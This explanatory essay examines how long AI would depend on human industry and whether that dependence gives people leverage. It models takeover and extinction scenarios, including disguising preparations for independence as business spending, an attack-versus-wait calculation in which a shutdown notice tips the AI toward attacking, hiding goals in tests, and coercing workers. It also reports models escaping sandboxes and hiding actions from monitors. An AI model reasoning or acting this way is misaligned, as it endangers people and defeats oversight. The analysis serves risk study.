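# How Long AI's Dependence on Human Industry Gives People Leverage

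## What AI needs from human industry, and why that might protect people

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and people build, supply and repair all of it. This dependence on human industry matters in the debate over whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Some critics of that fear argue that a hostile AI would need human workers for decades, which would give people time and bargaining power. Others answer that companies will automate the work because it is profitable to do so, and that the dependence could end within years.

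In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly, since the machines' existence was "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes this sentence as its starting point. Butler's comparison is awkward for his argument, because people depend on cattle and sheep but still decide how long each animal lives.

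A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour by itself, because extra resources and continued operation may help a system reach whatever objective it has. *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining control that people cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. It is a separate outcome from extinction, since people could permanently lose control and still live in comfort.

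*Leverage* is power over an AI, or over those who run it, that comes from being able to withhold work or supplies the AI needs. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, also counts people's ability to damage an AI if relations broke down, but that ability doesn't come from the AI's dependence on them.

### One question, followed back to the mine

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question travels by fibre-optic cable to a data centre, a building full of computers, where specialised chips compute the answer. If the data centre is overseas, the question almost certainly crosses the seabed, since submarine cables carry about 99% of international internet traffic, according to Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a 2026 map of the physical supply chain behind AI. AI's need for human workers starts with the cables. *How Long Until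 AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee's examples of human work included workers who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable and others who wriggle through crawl spaces to connect it.

A data centre is more like a factory than an office. A large site draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, and its demand can swing fast enough to cause problems for the grid, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, so the site also needs cooling, and often a lot of water. Technicians replace failed machines, and electricians and cooling engineers keep power and temperature within safe limits.

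The electricity comes from power stations, and people run those too. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, stresses that a power grid contains countless ordinary parts that can break, and that somebody has to make and install each replacement. Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage along the grid, are one of the bottlenecks on Globaia's map. Demand for them exceeds production, and customers wait years.

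AI also needs new chips, because existing ones eventually fail and a growing AI population needs more of them. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC etches circuits into thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its plants, known as fabs, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which builds all the world's extreme-ultraviolet scanners in the town of Veldhoven. Inside each scanner, a laser vaporises droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make the light that prints the circuits. Lee pictures thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, skill that experienced workers have and nobody has written down.

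Fabs also depend on raw materials, some from unexpected sources. High-purity quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Ukrainian steel mills have supplied neon gas for chipmakers' lasers, and Brazilian sugarcane goes into an insulating film inside Nvidia's processors. The supply chain includes miners, refinery operators, farm workers, lorry drivers and ships' crews, most of whom have no reason to think of themselves as working in AI.

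To keep running and to grow, AI needs mines, chip plants, power stations, transport and repair work as well as the data centres people usually picture. Together these make up the *AI production stack*, which Globaia divides into ten layers and 109 stages, spread over 15 countries and more than 100 companies. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The human work is therefore spread out too. Lee observes that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

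The map covers sites and companies. Cotra would also like a count of the workers AI systems need, which someone could update as the number falls. She guesses that today's systems need tens of millions.

Machines already do much of the physical labour in these industries, which can make them look more automated than they are. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that without people, output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero, however good the equipment. A combine harvester, for example, multiplies what a farmer can bring in, but with no farmers it sits in the field and nothing is harvested.

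### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a threshold for how far automation would have to go before an AI could do without all these workers. Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that sustains them: the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The whole set qualifies only if the AI systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died.

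The systems would have to do much more than stay switched on. Even that would require them to direct robots that repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the chips. Making copies could be easy at first, since the systems might compress themselves into smaller models and fit more of them on the same hardware. Once they could fit no more, they would need new hardware, and so would have to mine quartz, produce wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations. Growing much further would mean finding substitutes for scarce materials, coping with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and preparing for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra does not require that the systems also make themselves more intelligent, though she expects that they would.

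Whether an AI meets the definition depends on what has been deployed as well as on what the AI can do. Suppose an AI could handle every part of building and servicing a power station if it had robots, but electricity companies still send human crews. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would have the skill but not the robots, and would need to get them built and in place before the grid failed. Cotra allows that it might find a creative way to survive, but it would still be a dependent system on the day of the disaster.

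The skill to control robots and the hardware itself may well arrive at different times. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote jobs collectively already involve real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. It would still lack actuators, the motor-driven parts that push, grip and turn things, which have to be made in factories. Cotra's later post takes a similar view, that once AI can pick up new skills quickly, automating the production stack is mainly a matter of deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators. Much of the disagreement is about how much else would be needed. Hardware alone would not be enough either, since, as AI Impacts notes, most people have perfectly good hands and still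 find it hard to learn a particular skill.

The *period of dependence* is the time until self-sufficient AI exists. It may be hard to tell when this period ends. Cotra expects a stretch in which robots do most of the work, people still do occasional tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. Mohseni's model treats independence as a matter of degree, measured by θ, the fraction of an AI's full productivity that remains when people no longer receive enough resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. θ is 0 if the AI can produce nothing without people and 1 if it loses no productivity.

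### Why being needed might help

The simplest protection is that an AI with plans for the future would destroy its own means of support if it destroyed the workforce. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, adds that this dependence would matter even while the AI was still trying to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes his team's study of how an AI might cause extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases. The AI would have to acquire the aim of extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It could not finish without that last ability, because survivors would be scattered and reaching them would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

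People might also bargain by refusing work or supplies unless an AI or its owners behaved acceptably. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model of evolution to describe a slower mechanism that involves no bargaining. AI systems that share the same technology can fail together, and people then do much of the work of restoring them. If people first restore the systems that have benefited them, helpful behaviour spreads, even though being helpful uses resources that a system could have used to multiply.

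According to Lo and Zhao, this holds only if people can tell the helpful systems from the rest and the systems do not become too good at restoring themselves. In their model, when AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population weakens the AI population, so AI never drives human numbers to zero. That result depends on the model's assumptions and concerns only survival, so the human population could still become much smaller than it is today.

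### Three claims

The argument from dependence usually arrives as one piece. It contains at least three claims:

1. An AI that killed everyone now would end itself.
2. This will stay true for many years.
3. People can use the interval to keep control.

Suppose a misaligned AI does excellent research for its owners and hides its goals. Fifty thousand technicians still service the power stations and chip plants it runs on. If they all died tonight, nothing could take over their work in time, so the AI would not survive killing everyone. But its owners want cheaper chips and have already ordered robots for those plants, with delivery in three years. The AI only has to be useful and wait. Nobody withholds anything from it in the meantime, because the technicians work for forty employers in a dozen countries, need their wages, and, like their managers, have noticed nothing wrong.

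In this story the AI depends on people completely, the dependence is nearly over, and it has bought people no control whatever.

A long period of dependence would not guarantee that people stay in control. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still needing people for key physical tasks. Lee, who is far more sceptical about robots, grants that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly, though he hopes people would not tolerate it. In such *AI-directed human labour*, people do physical work on step-by-step instructions from an AI that supplies the expertise, so the AI still needs their bodies but not their judgement. Conversely, even a few years of dependence might be enough for people to keep control if they knew what they were facing and had agreed on what to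 do.

The three claims need different evidence. Anyone can check the first against how power stations and chip factories work today. The second, about how long the first will stay true, is a forecast about robots, investment and skill. The third, about whether people can use that time, depends on who could refuse to work, whether they would notice a reason to, and whether enough of them would act together.

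### Who broadly holds what

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. AI Impacts makes this point in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. Cotra, who is much more worried about AI takeover than Lee is, agrees that AI systems would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient.

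The AI Impacts post also doesn't claim that the dependence must last for decades. It concedes that an AI could learn the necessary skills, test them, or talk skilled people into helping, but argues that these steps would be difficult or easier to detect. One reader commented that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many more.

Lee's median estimate is that AI will depend on human industry for 50 years, while Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten. Binder and researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, agree with Cotra at least in expecting automation to end the dependence soon after AI can do the work.

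Binder expects automation to come soon after artificial general intelligence, but he doesn't claim that this will happen soon. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He thinks current systems are not close to it, and he writes that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A reader could accept everything he says about the speed of automation and still expect AI to need people for another quarter of a century.

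## How long AI could run without people, and whether that deters an attack

If an AI killed everyone today, it would lose its power supply, spare parts and source of new chips at different times. The timing affects how strongly this dependence on people deters an attack. If the first serious shortage came after ten days, the AI would already need to know how to do the work of the people it had killed, but if it came after ten years, the AI might have time to learn.

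### Power, cooling and spare parts

Electricity would probably fail first. Supply on a grid has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls make most of the small corrections, but people in control rooms deal with many of the larger problems. In a serious fault, protective equipment disconnects power stations to prevent damage, and each disconnection can push the rest of the grid further out of balance. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power this way within seconds on 28 April 2025, and engineers worked into the night to restore it. If the engineers were dead, the AI would have to restart the grid itself or do without it.

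Fuel is a separate limit. Gas-fired stations mostly burn gas straight from the pipeline, so they would last about as long as the pipeline kept working. Coal stations often store enough coal on site to run for weeks. A nuclear reactor can run for more than a year between refuellings, but it normally shuts down when the grid around it fails. Hydroelectric dams and solar panels need no fuel.

People who argue online about AI takeover disagree about how long electricity would last without people. Some expect the grid to collapse within days and the generators to break within weeks or months. Others think nuclear and hydroelectric stations could run unattended for weeks or months, and solar panels for far longer. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a grid can collapse while individual power stations still work. An AI might manage without the grid if it had one working power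 station and an intact line from it to a data centre.

The deaths would also cut demand for electricity. Data centres use only a few per cent of the world's supply, so an AI that could switch off everything else would have a lot of fuel to spare. Suppose a region has twenty identical coal stations, each with enough coal for 60 days, and the AI needs only one of them. The region's coal would then last 1,200 days, a little over three years. But the AI would need machines to load the coal stored at the other nineteen stations, move it and keep the railway clear.

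The data centre also needs maintenance. If the pumps or fans stop, the servers have to shut down within minutes or overheat. Over weeks and months, filters clog, seals leak and treated cooling water runs low. An AI could cope with some of this by leaving part of the building idle and moving its work away from broken equipment. Operators also keep spare parts on site, but a person or machine still has to fit them.

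### How long the chips would last

Chips would last much longer than the power supply. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) at about five to seven years. If the average is six years and we assume for simplicity that a chip's age doesn't affect its chance of failing, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−t/6), or about 85% after one year, 61% after three and 37% after six. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 46 a day at first, and an AI with no repair crew could keep running for quite a while despite those losses.

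The figure of five to seven years is old and may not be the right one here. Companies retire many chips that still work, because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. An AI with no prospect of newer chips would keep each one until it broke, and could make them last longer by keeping them cool and free of dust. Some estimates for chips treated this way run to decades. But chips running at full load in a hot, crowded building might not last six years. The averages in this table are illustrative values chosen to cover that range, not measurements.

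| Average chip life | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | Time until 10% remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 72% | 37% | 14% | 4% | 7 years |
| 6 years | 85% | 61% | 37% | 19% | 14 years |
| 20 years | 95% | 86% | 74% | 61% | 46 years |

The last column is there because an AI that had killed everyone would have no customers to serve. It might manage with a tenth of its chips, or a hundredth, if it only had to run some robots and work out how to rebuild. If the chips last *m* years on average and the AI can get by on a fraction *f* of them, it has m × ln(1/f) years before it runs short. With a six-year average life, that is 14 years if it needs a tenth of the chips and 28 years if it needs a hundredth. New chips in warehouses would give it longer.

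Fourteen years may not be enough to start making chips again. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the chip plants. An AI that took as long would probably run out of chips first if they lasted six years on average, but might restart production just in time if they lasted twenty.

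However, it might not have to restart those plants. The chip industry has spent decades reducing the cost of each chip, and a much simpler industry could make chips at a higher cost. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws circuits with a beam of electrons. It can draw finer lines than ASML's scanners, and the machines are far easier to build, but they are too slow for companies to mass-produce chips with them. An AI with no competitors could run warehouses full of these machines and accept the slow output.

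### Why killing everyone might be suicide

Yudkowsky had pictured everyone falling dead at once. AI Impacts first replies that both sides in a conflict can lose. If an AI killed the people who kept it running and could not take over their jobs, it would soon stop running too. This would matter to an AI with long-term goals, because it would have to survive to keep pursuing them.

AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to run the power stations and chip plants by itself, but the AI couldn't be confident of this without trying. If it killed everyone first, its whole future would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as human ones would greatly reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

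The AI could practise running without people first, but AI Impacts replies that people would probably notice. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it should be fairly easy to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid. People might even ask an AI to show that it could rebuild itself, for instance by designing a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the materials it finds. AI Impacts regards this as an obviously dangerous request.

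The AI could also force or persuade skilled workers to keep everything running while it learns. AI Impacts thinks this would be significantly harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing, because the AI would need all the relevant workers, who live all over the world.

Dependence on people may not deter an AI that does not care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts that its argument would not apply to an AI without long-term goals, but says such an AI would also have less reason to seek power, and so to kill everybody. Still, some people do kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts thinks the AI equivalent deserves attention even if it seems the smaller problem.

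The weakest part of this argument is the claim that people would notice in time that the AI was practicing. They might well notice and not object. If a chip company pays an AI to run its night shift, the AI practices openly, with a manager's approval. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* includes a similar claim, that people would see an AI building ordinary robotic infrastructure and attack it before it was complete. That is plausible for a secret robot factory, but much less plausible for one with shareholders and customers.

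The argument is stronger when applied to the present. An AI that attacked this year could not have practised most of these jobs, even in secret, because hardly anyone has let an AI try them.

### What an AI could prepare in advance

Readers also raised objections to the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One replied that an AI able to kill everyone instantly must already have made itself independent of people. The reader thought such an AI would surely foresee the problem and avoid so obvious a mistake.

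This may be right about the AI that Yudkowsky has in mind, but killing people and replacing them take different skills. In Scientific American, Vermeer reports that his team at RAND thought someone probably could design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected. Designing a disease does not require knowing how to run a chip plant, so an AI could for a time be able to kill most people but unable to survive without them. The reader who raised the objection thought this period was more likely to last a year or two than a few days, assuming the AI could improve itself without restriction, and especially if people it had deceived were helping.

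Another reader complained that AI Impacts had not tried to see the problem from the AI's side. The reader suggested asking what you could do to help an AI keep running without people if you had the influence of a chief financial officer at a medium-sized technology company. The reader thought people might realistically hand that much influence to an AI in the next decade or two.

Quite a lot of the preparation for running AI without people could probably pass as ordinary business spending. A finance chief could approve a solar farm next to the data centre, a five-year supply of spare pumps and a contract for maintenance robots. Blackouts and late deliveries cost money, so each purchase would have an honest justification and the auditors would have no reason to object.

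Preparations like these also suggest that AI Impacts overstates the requirement when it says that an AI would have to test its ability to recreate the entire supply chain. The AI could attack without a working chip plant if it had good reason to believe that it could have one before its chips ran out, which might be 14 years or more after the attack. On the day of the attack, it would need power, cooling and enough robots to maintain both. For most other things, it could use what people had left behind while it learned to make replacements.

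How much it could learn depends partly on its robots. One reader of the post was "highly suspicious to the point of disbelief" that people have any knowledge a future AI couldn't recover, provided that the AI knew the knowledge had once existed and could perceive and handle things at least as well as a person. Lee doubts that the humanoid robots now on sale come anywhere near a person's ability to perceive and handle things. An AI with clumsy robots might know what was wrong with a pump and still be unable to fix it.

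### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

The most extreme version of living off the remains needs no data centre. Suppose everyone dies at once, and a single chip is left running on a solar panel. The AI on the chip is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and remotely operates two robots. It can start another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and it can use the robots to build more robots from salvaged parts.

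People who think AI could keep running without humans point out that solar panels can last for 30 years. The AI could find decent graphics chips in houses on any street, and far more in data centres. Its robots would not have to be very good at first. Students have built remotely operated robots without fingers for about $20,000, and these can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. Robots could also repair each other.

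Sceptics argue that chips, panels and robots all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Their main reason is that the grid would fail within about two weeks, stopping every rebuilding project. This is a serious objection for an AI in an ordinary data centre, but a weak one for an AI running on its own solar panel. Many home solar systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, but a resourceful electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and some wire, so an AI of von Neumann's ability with working robots presumably could too. Sceptics who accept that the AI starts with off-grid power have few other objections to a slow recovery.

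They can still question the story's starting assumption that the AI fits on one chip. Today's most capable systems run on many chips joined by very fast connections, which graphics cards taken from people's houses would not have. An AI that needs a whole data centre also needs the power and cooling to run it, so it would still depend on human industry. Future systems may need far less hardware, but we can only guess how much less.

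The robots must also build new robots faster than the old ones wear out. Suppose two robots need three months to build a third, so each new robot takes six months of one robot's work. A robot that lasts a year can then build two successors, and the population grows. If robots last only two months, each builds a third of a successor, and the population dies out however clever the AI is. Repairs would make each robot last longer but leave less time for building or searching for parts. Lee allowed that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. It would need a good supply of replacements.

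Nobody on either side expects the scavengers to be making advanced chips soon. Some guesses run to centuries, and one sceptical guess for an AI that had not automated the economy beforehand is 300 to 3,000 years. None of these numbers comes from a model, but they show why it matters how long chips last. If 100 million chips survived the disaster and lasted 20 years on average, about 670,000 would still be working a century later, compared with about six chips if the average life were six years.

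### Survivors and slower attacks

All this assumes that everyone dies at once, which may be the hardest part to achieve. Vermeer's team at RAND hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. It concluded that even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

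The team did find routes to extinction. A combination of pathogens might kill everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases, which persist in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, might also cause extinction. But the AI would have to get chemical plants to produce those gases on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing, and today chemical plants need people to run them.

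Survivors make the AI's position worse than it was in the story with the solar panel. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* points out that the AI needs electricity to run and people can survive without it. An AI confined to a few data centres is also vulnerable to sabotage, airstrikes and power cuts. Eight hundred thousand people scattered around the world could do a lot of damage to power lines. The AI would have to repair and defend its infrastructure at the same time, with whatever robots it had when the attack began.

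RAND's condition that the AI must be able to carry on without people is therefore demanding. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four of the capabilities his team listed, perhaps without intending to.

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND studied the wrong event. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that those who seize power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

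On this reply, RAND's survival condition still applies, but the AI no longer has to meet it on the day of the attack. It could take over first, keep people working in the power stations and chip plants, and become independent later. The Dutch comparison is imperfect, because Germany had its own soldiers, factories and power stations before it invaded. An AI that depended on the people it had conquered would be in a weaker position than the German army was.

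Yudkowsky's own later work is closer to the Observatory's story than to everyone dropping dead in the same second. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, follows an AI called Sable that escapes from the company Galvanic. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, Sable weakens humanity in a way that makes people invest even more in computing for AI, and gradually uses their dependence on it to secure its position. It later develops tiny molecular machines and fusion reactors. The story ends without a coordinated strike, as Sable's power plants and factories multiply until the Earth is too hot for people.

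*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the book's website, accepts that AI needs a physical base, stating at the start that there is no "digital realm" independent of physical infrastructure. But *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* treats the story's slow build-up as unnecessary. The authors deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable would easily have become superintelligent. The story could then have skipped most of the expansion.

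If an AI could invent molecular machines that quickly, it would hardly matter how long coal piles and spare pumps lasted, because the AI would no longer need the industry that uses them. An AI limited to machines familiar to engineers would still have to keep running through the first few weeks without people.

### Attack now or wait

An AI that could not yet run without people, but expected to be able to later, would have to weigh attacking early against waiting. A simple rule, with invented numbers, illustrates what that choice depends on.

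Let *q* be the chance that the AI survives alone if it attacks now, and *w* the chance that it reaches independence if it waits. If the AI values success equally either way, it does better by attacking only when *q* is greater than *w*. With *q* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.40, it does better by waiting, unless it values early success more than eight times as much as later success.

Now suppose the AI learns that its owners will shut it down next month, and *w* falls to 0.02. Attacking becomes the better choice, even though it will fail 19 times out of 20 and the AI needs people exactly as much as before. That dependence keeps *q* low, but it deters an attack only as long as the AI expects more from waiting. Announcing a shutdown well in advance could therefore be more dangerous than carrying it out at once, because the announcement lowers *w* while the AI can still act.

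Things other than shutdown could also lower *w*. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even if humanity were no match for a superintelligence, the next one people built might be. An AI that left people alive would have to make all its infrastructure robust against that rival, and might find it easier to kill them first. But until it could run that infrastructure itself, killing them would also cut off its power supply.

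A long wait is risky. Suppose people have a 10% chance each year of discovering the AI, replacing it or building a rival that defeats it. If independence is *n* years away, *w* is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 59% for five years, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. With *q* fixed at 0.05, waiting is better than attacking if independence is at most about 28 years away. On Lee's median estimate of 50 years, *w* would be about half of one per cent, and the AI would do better to attack.

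This weakens the case for finding a long period of dependence reassuring, because the longer the AI has to wait, the less it gives up by attacking early. In practice, though, *q* would fall as the wait grew. If the robots and skills it needs are 50 years away, an AI that killed everyone now would have far less than a 5% chance of surviving alone. Attacking now and waiting would both look terrible to it, so it might look for a third option.

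An AI has several alternatives to attacking. It could earn money online, pay its own server bills and live quietly among people, in which case it would want human society to continue. It could also bargain, or take control without killing anyone. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects that the cheapest and quickest way for a greedy AI to become self-sufficient would be to keep some people around, possibly for generations. If any of these options looks better to the AI than an attack, it will not attack, even when *q* is greater than *w*.

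The rule also assumes an AI that has long-term goals and estimates its chances sensibly. An AI that overestimated its skills might attack even if its true *q* were zero. Another reader of the same post worried about this more than about a brilliant enemy, comparing the first to a nuclear meltdown and the second to a nuclear war. The reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a program that someone built out of a chatbot in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. The successor acts out the role of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computing power, communications and electricity to do terrible harm. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to contact the right people, but the phones no longer work and nobody is there to answer them.

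## Whether people could use the dependence to keep control

Medieval lords relied on peasants for nearly everything they ate, and they ruled the peasants anyway. An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep enough of them alive, but the workers may still have no say in what it does. To use the AI's dependence as leverage, people have to realise that they face a threat, agree to withhold something the AI needs, and hold out for long enough despite the hardship. This fails if the AI can replace the people who refuse, win them over or frighten them into giving in.

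### How leverage can fail

Recognising the threat is probably the hardest part. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites research suggesting that AI models may hide misaligned goals during safety tests. If an AI kept hiding its goals, people would go on supplying everything it needed, because they would see no reason to stop working for a system that seemed to work well.

Even a real warning may be hard to act on. Suppose researchers find that a model lied about its goals in three tests out of 10,000. The company retrains it and the lying stops. The researchers can't tell whether the retraining removed those goals or taught the model to hide them better. They would struggle to persuade a power company to cut off a large customer on that evidence.

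Even if the evidence convinced one company, its customers could move to a competitor whose AI might have the same fault. Countries have a similar problem. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots of an automated economy, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and that even if the United States and China both held back, some other country would take the profits. But he is talking about a permanent ban, and it might be easier to get everyone to stop for a month.

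Those who refuse also have to be hard to replace. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. They seemed indispensable, but President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, while supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced number of flights running. An AI with money could also hire strike-breakers. If it directed their work, it would have far more candidates, because the replacements would only need to follow instructions.

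An AI might not need strike-breakers if it could get the strikers back to work by offering them double pay or threatening to publish their private messages. Cotra thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building the infrastructure the systems need, perhaps in secret.

### Stopping the models

The company that runs a model can act fastest, because it controls the computers the model runs on. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several models with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI said the models communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

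OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. For the latest models it planned to release, it also paused reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run as well. The new security work was very costly and delayed the company's most advanced research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

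OpenAI also set a time limit for deciding whether to stop a model. Automatic monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the staff responsible. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

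In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a route that takes some effort might still exist.

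Two outside reviewers, METR and the safety group Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

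Operators can evidently still stop their own systems, even when stopping is expensive. But OpenAI had an unusually clear reason to stop, because its agents had broken into other people's computers. Monitors would have nothing to report if an AI hid its goals and broke no rules. Both pauses also covered only OpenAI's own models, so they don't show whether competing companies would stop together.

OpenAI's August pause did not show what happens when customers lose a service they rely on. As the company pointed out, the pause covered only some research and training and did not apply to customer-facing products. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop any system it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it makes that judgement itself and earns money from those systems.

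Governments can intervene at this point too. The United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Binder mentions the episode as a sign of how good such models had become at hacking.

### Cutting off electricity, chips and labour

A grid operator can disconnect a data centre in seconds. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires large new electricity users to accept being cut off in an emergency. The law is meant to protect the grid, but the same cutoff would work just as well against a dangerous AI if the data centre had no power supply of its own.

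Texas took a slower approach on 3 August 2026, when its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's electricity regulators and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to connect no more data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Abbott gave his priorities as affordable energy, a reliable grid and enough water, and was not trying to restrain a misaligned AI.

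Companies had ways around the order from the start. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) told developers that projects might be exempt if they had their own power plants or were in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised those in a hurry to consider starting up without going through ERCOT.

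In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. Campaigners then noticed that some construction permits were still going through, and the agency shut down its automated filing system, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The agency returned to normal reviews in mid-November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. Its first data-centre permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern's *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (2026).

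Abbott had lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium of her own after she takes office on 19 January. On 3 December ERCOT was still working on the audit, which it planned to finish by 10 December, and it planned to present the findings to regulators a week later. About 95% of the projects had answered its questions, but only six of more than 400 were willing to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

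The Texas order is encouraging in one respect, which is that Texans did not have to recognise a misaligned AI to delay the data centres it might run in. Worries about water and electricity were enough, and they brought Democrats and Republicans together. But such a pause affects only growth, since data centres already on the grid keep running. It is also likely to end once companies have dealt with the complaints. One way to do that is to generate power on site, which also means the grid operator cannot cut off a data centre's power. Kern's examples of what companies are actually building include a Chevron plant for Microsoft that does not use the grid.

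Fewer people would have to agree to withhold chips, because TSMC and ASML have so few substitutes. But installed chips would keep working for years, so an embargo could stop a misaligned AI from growing but be useless in an emergency.

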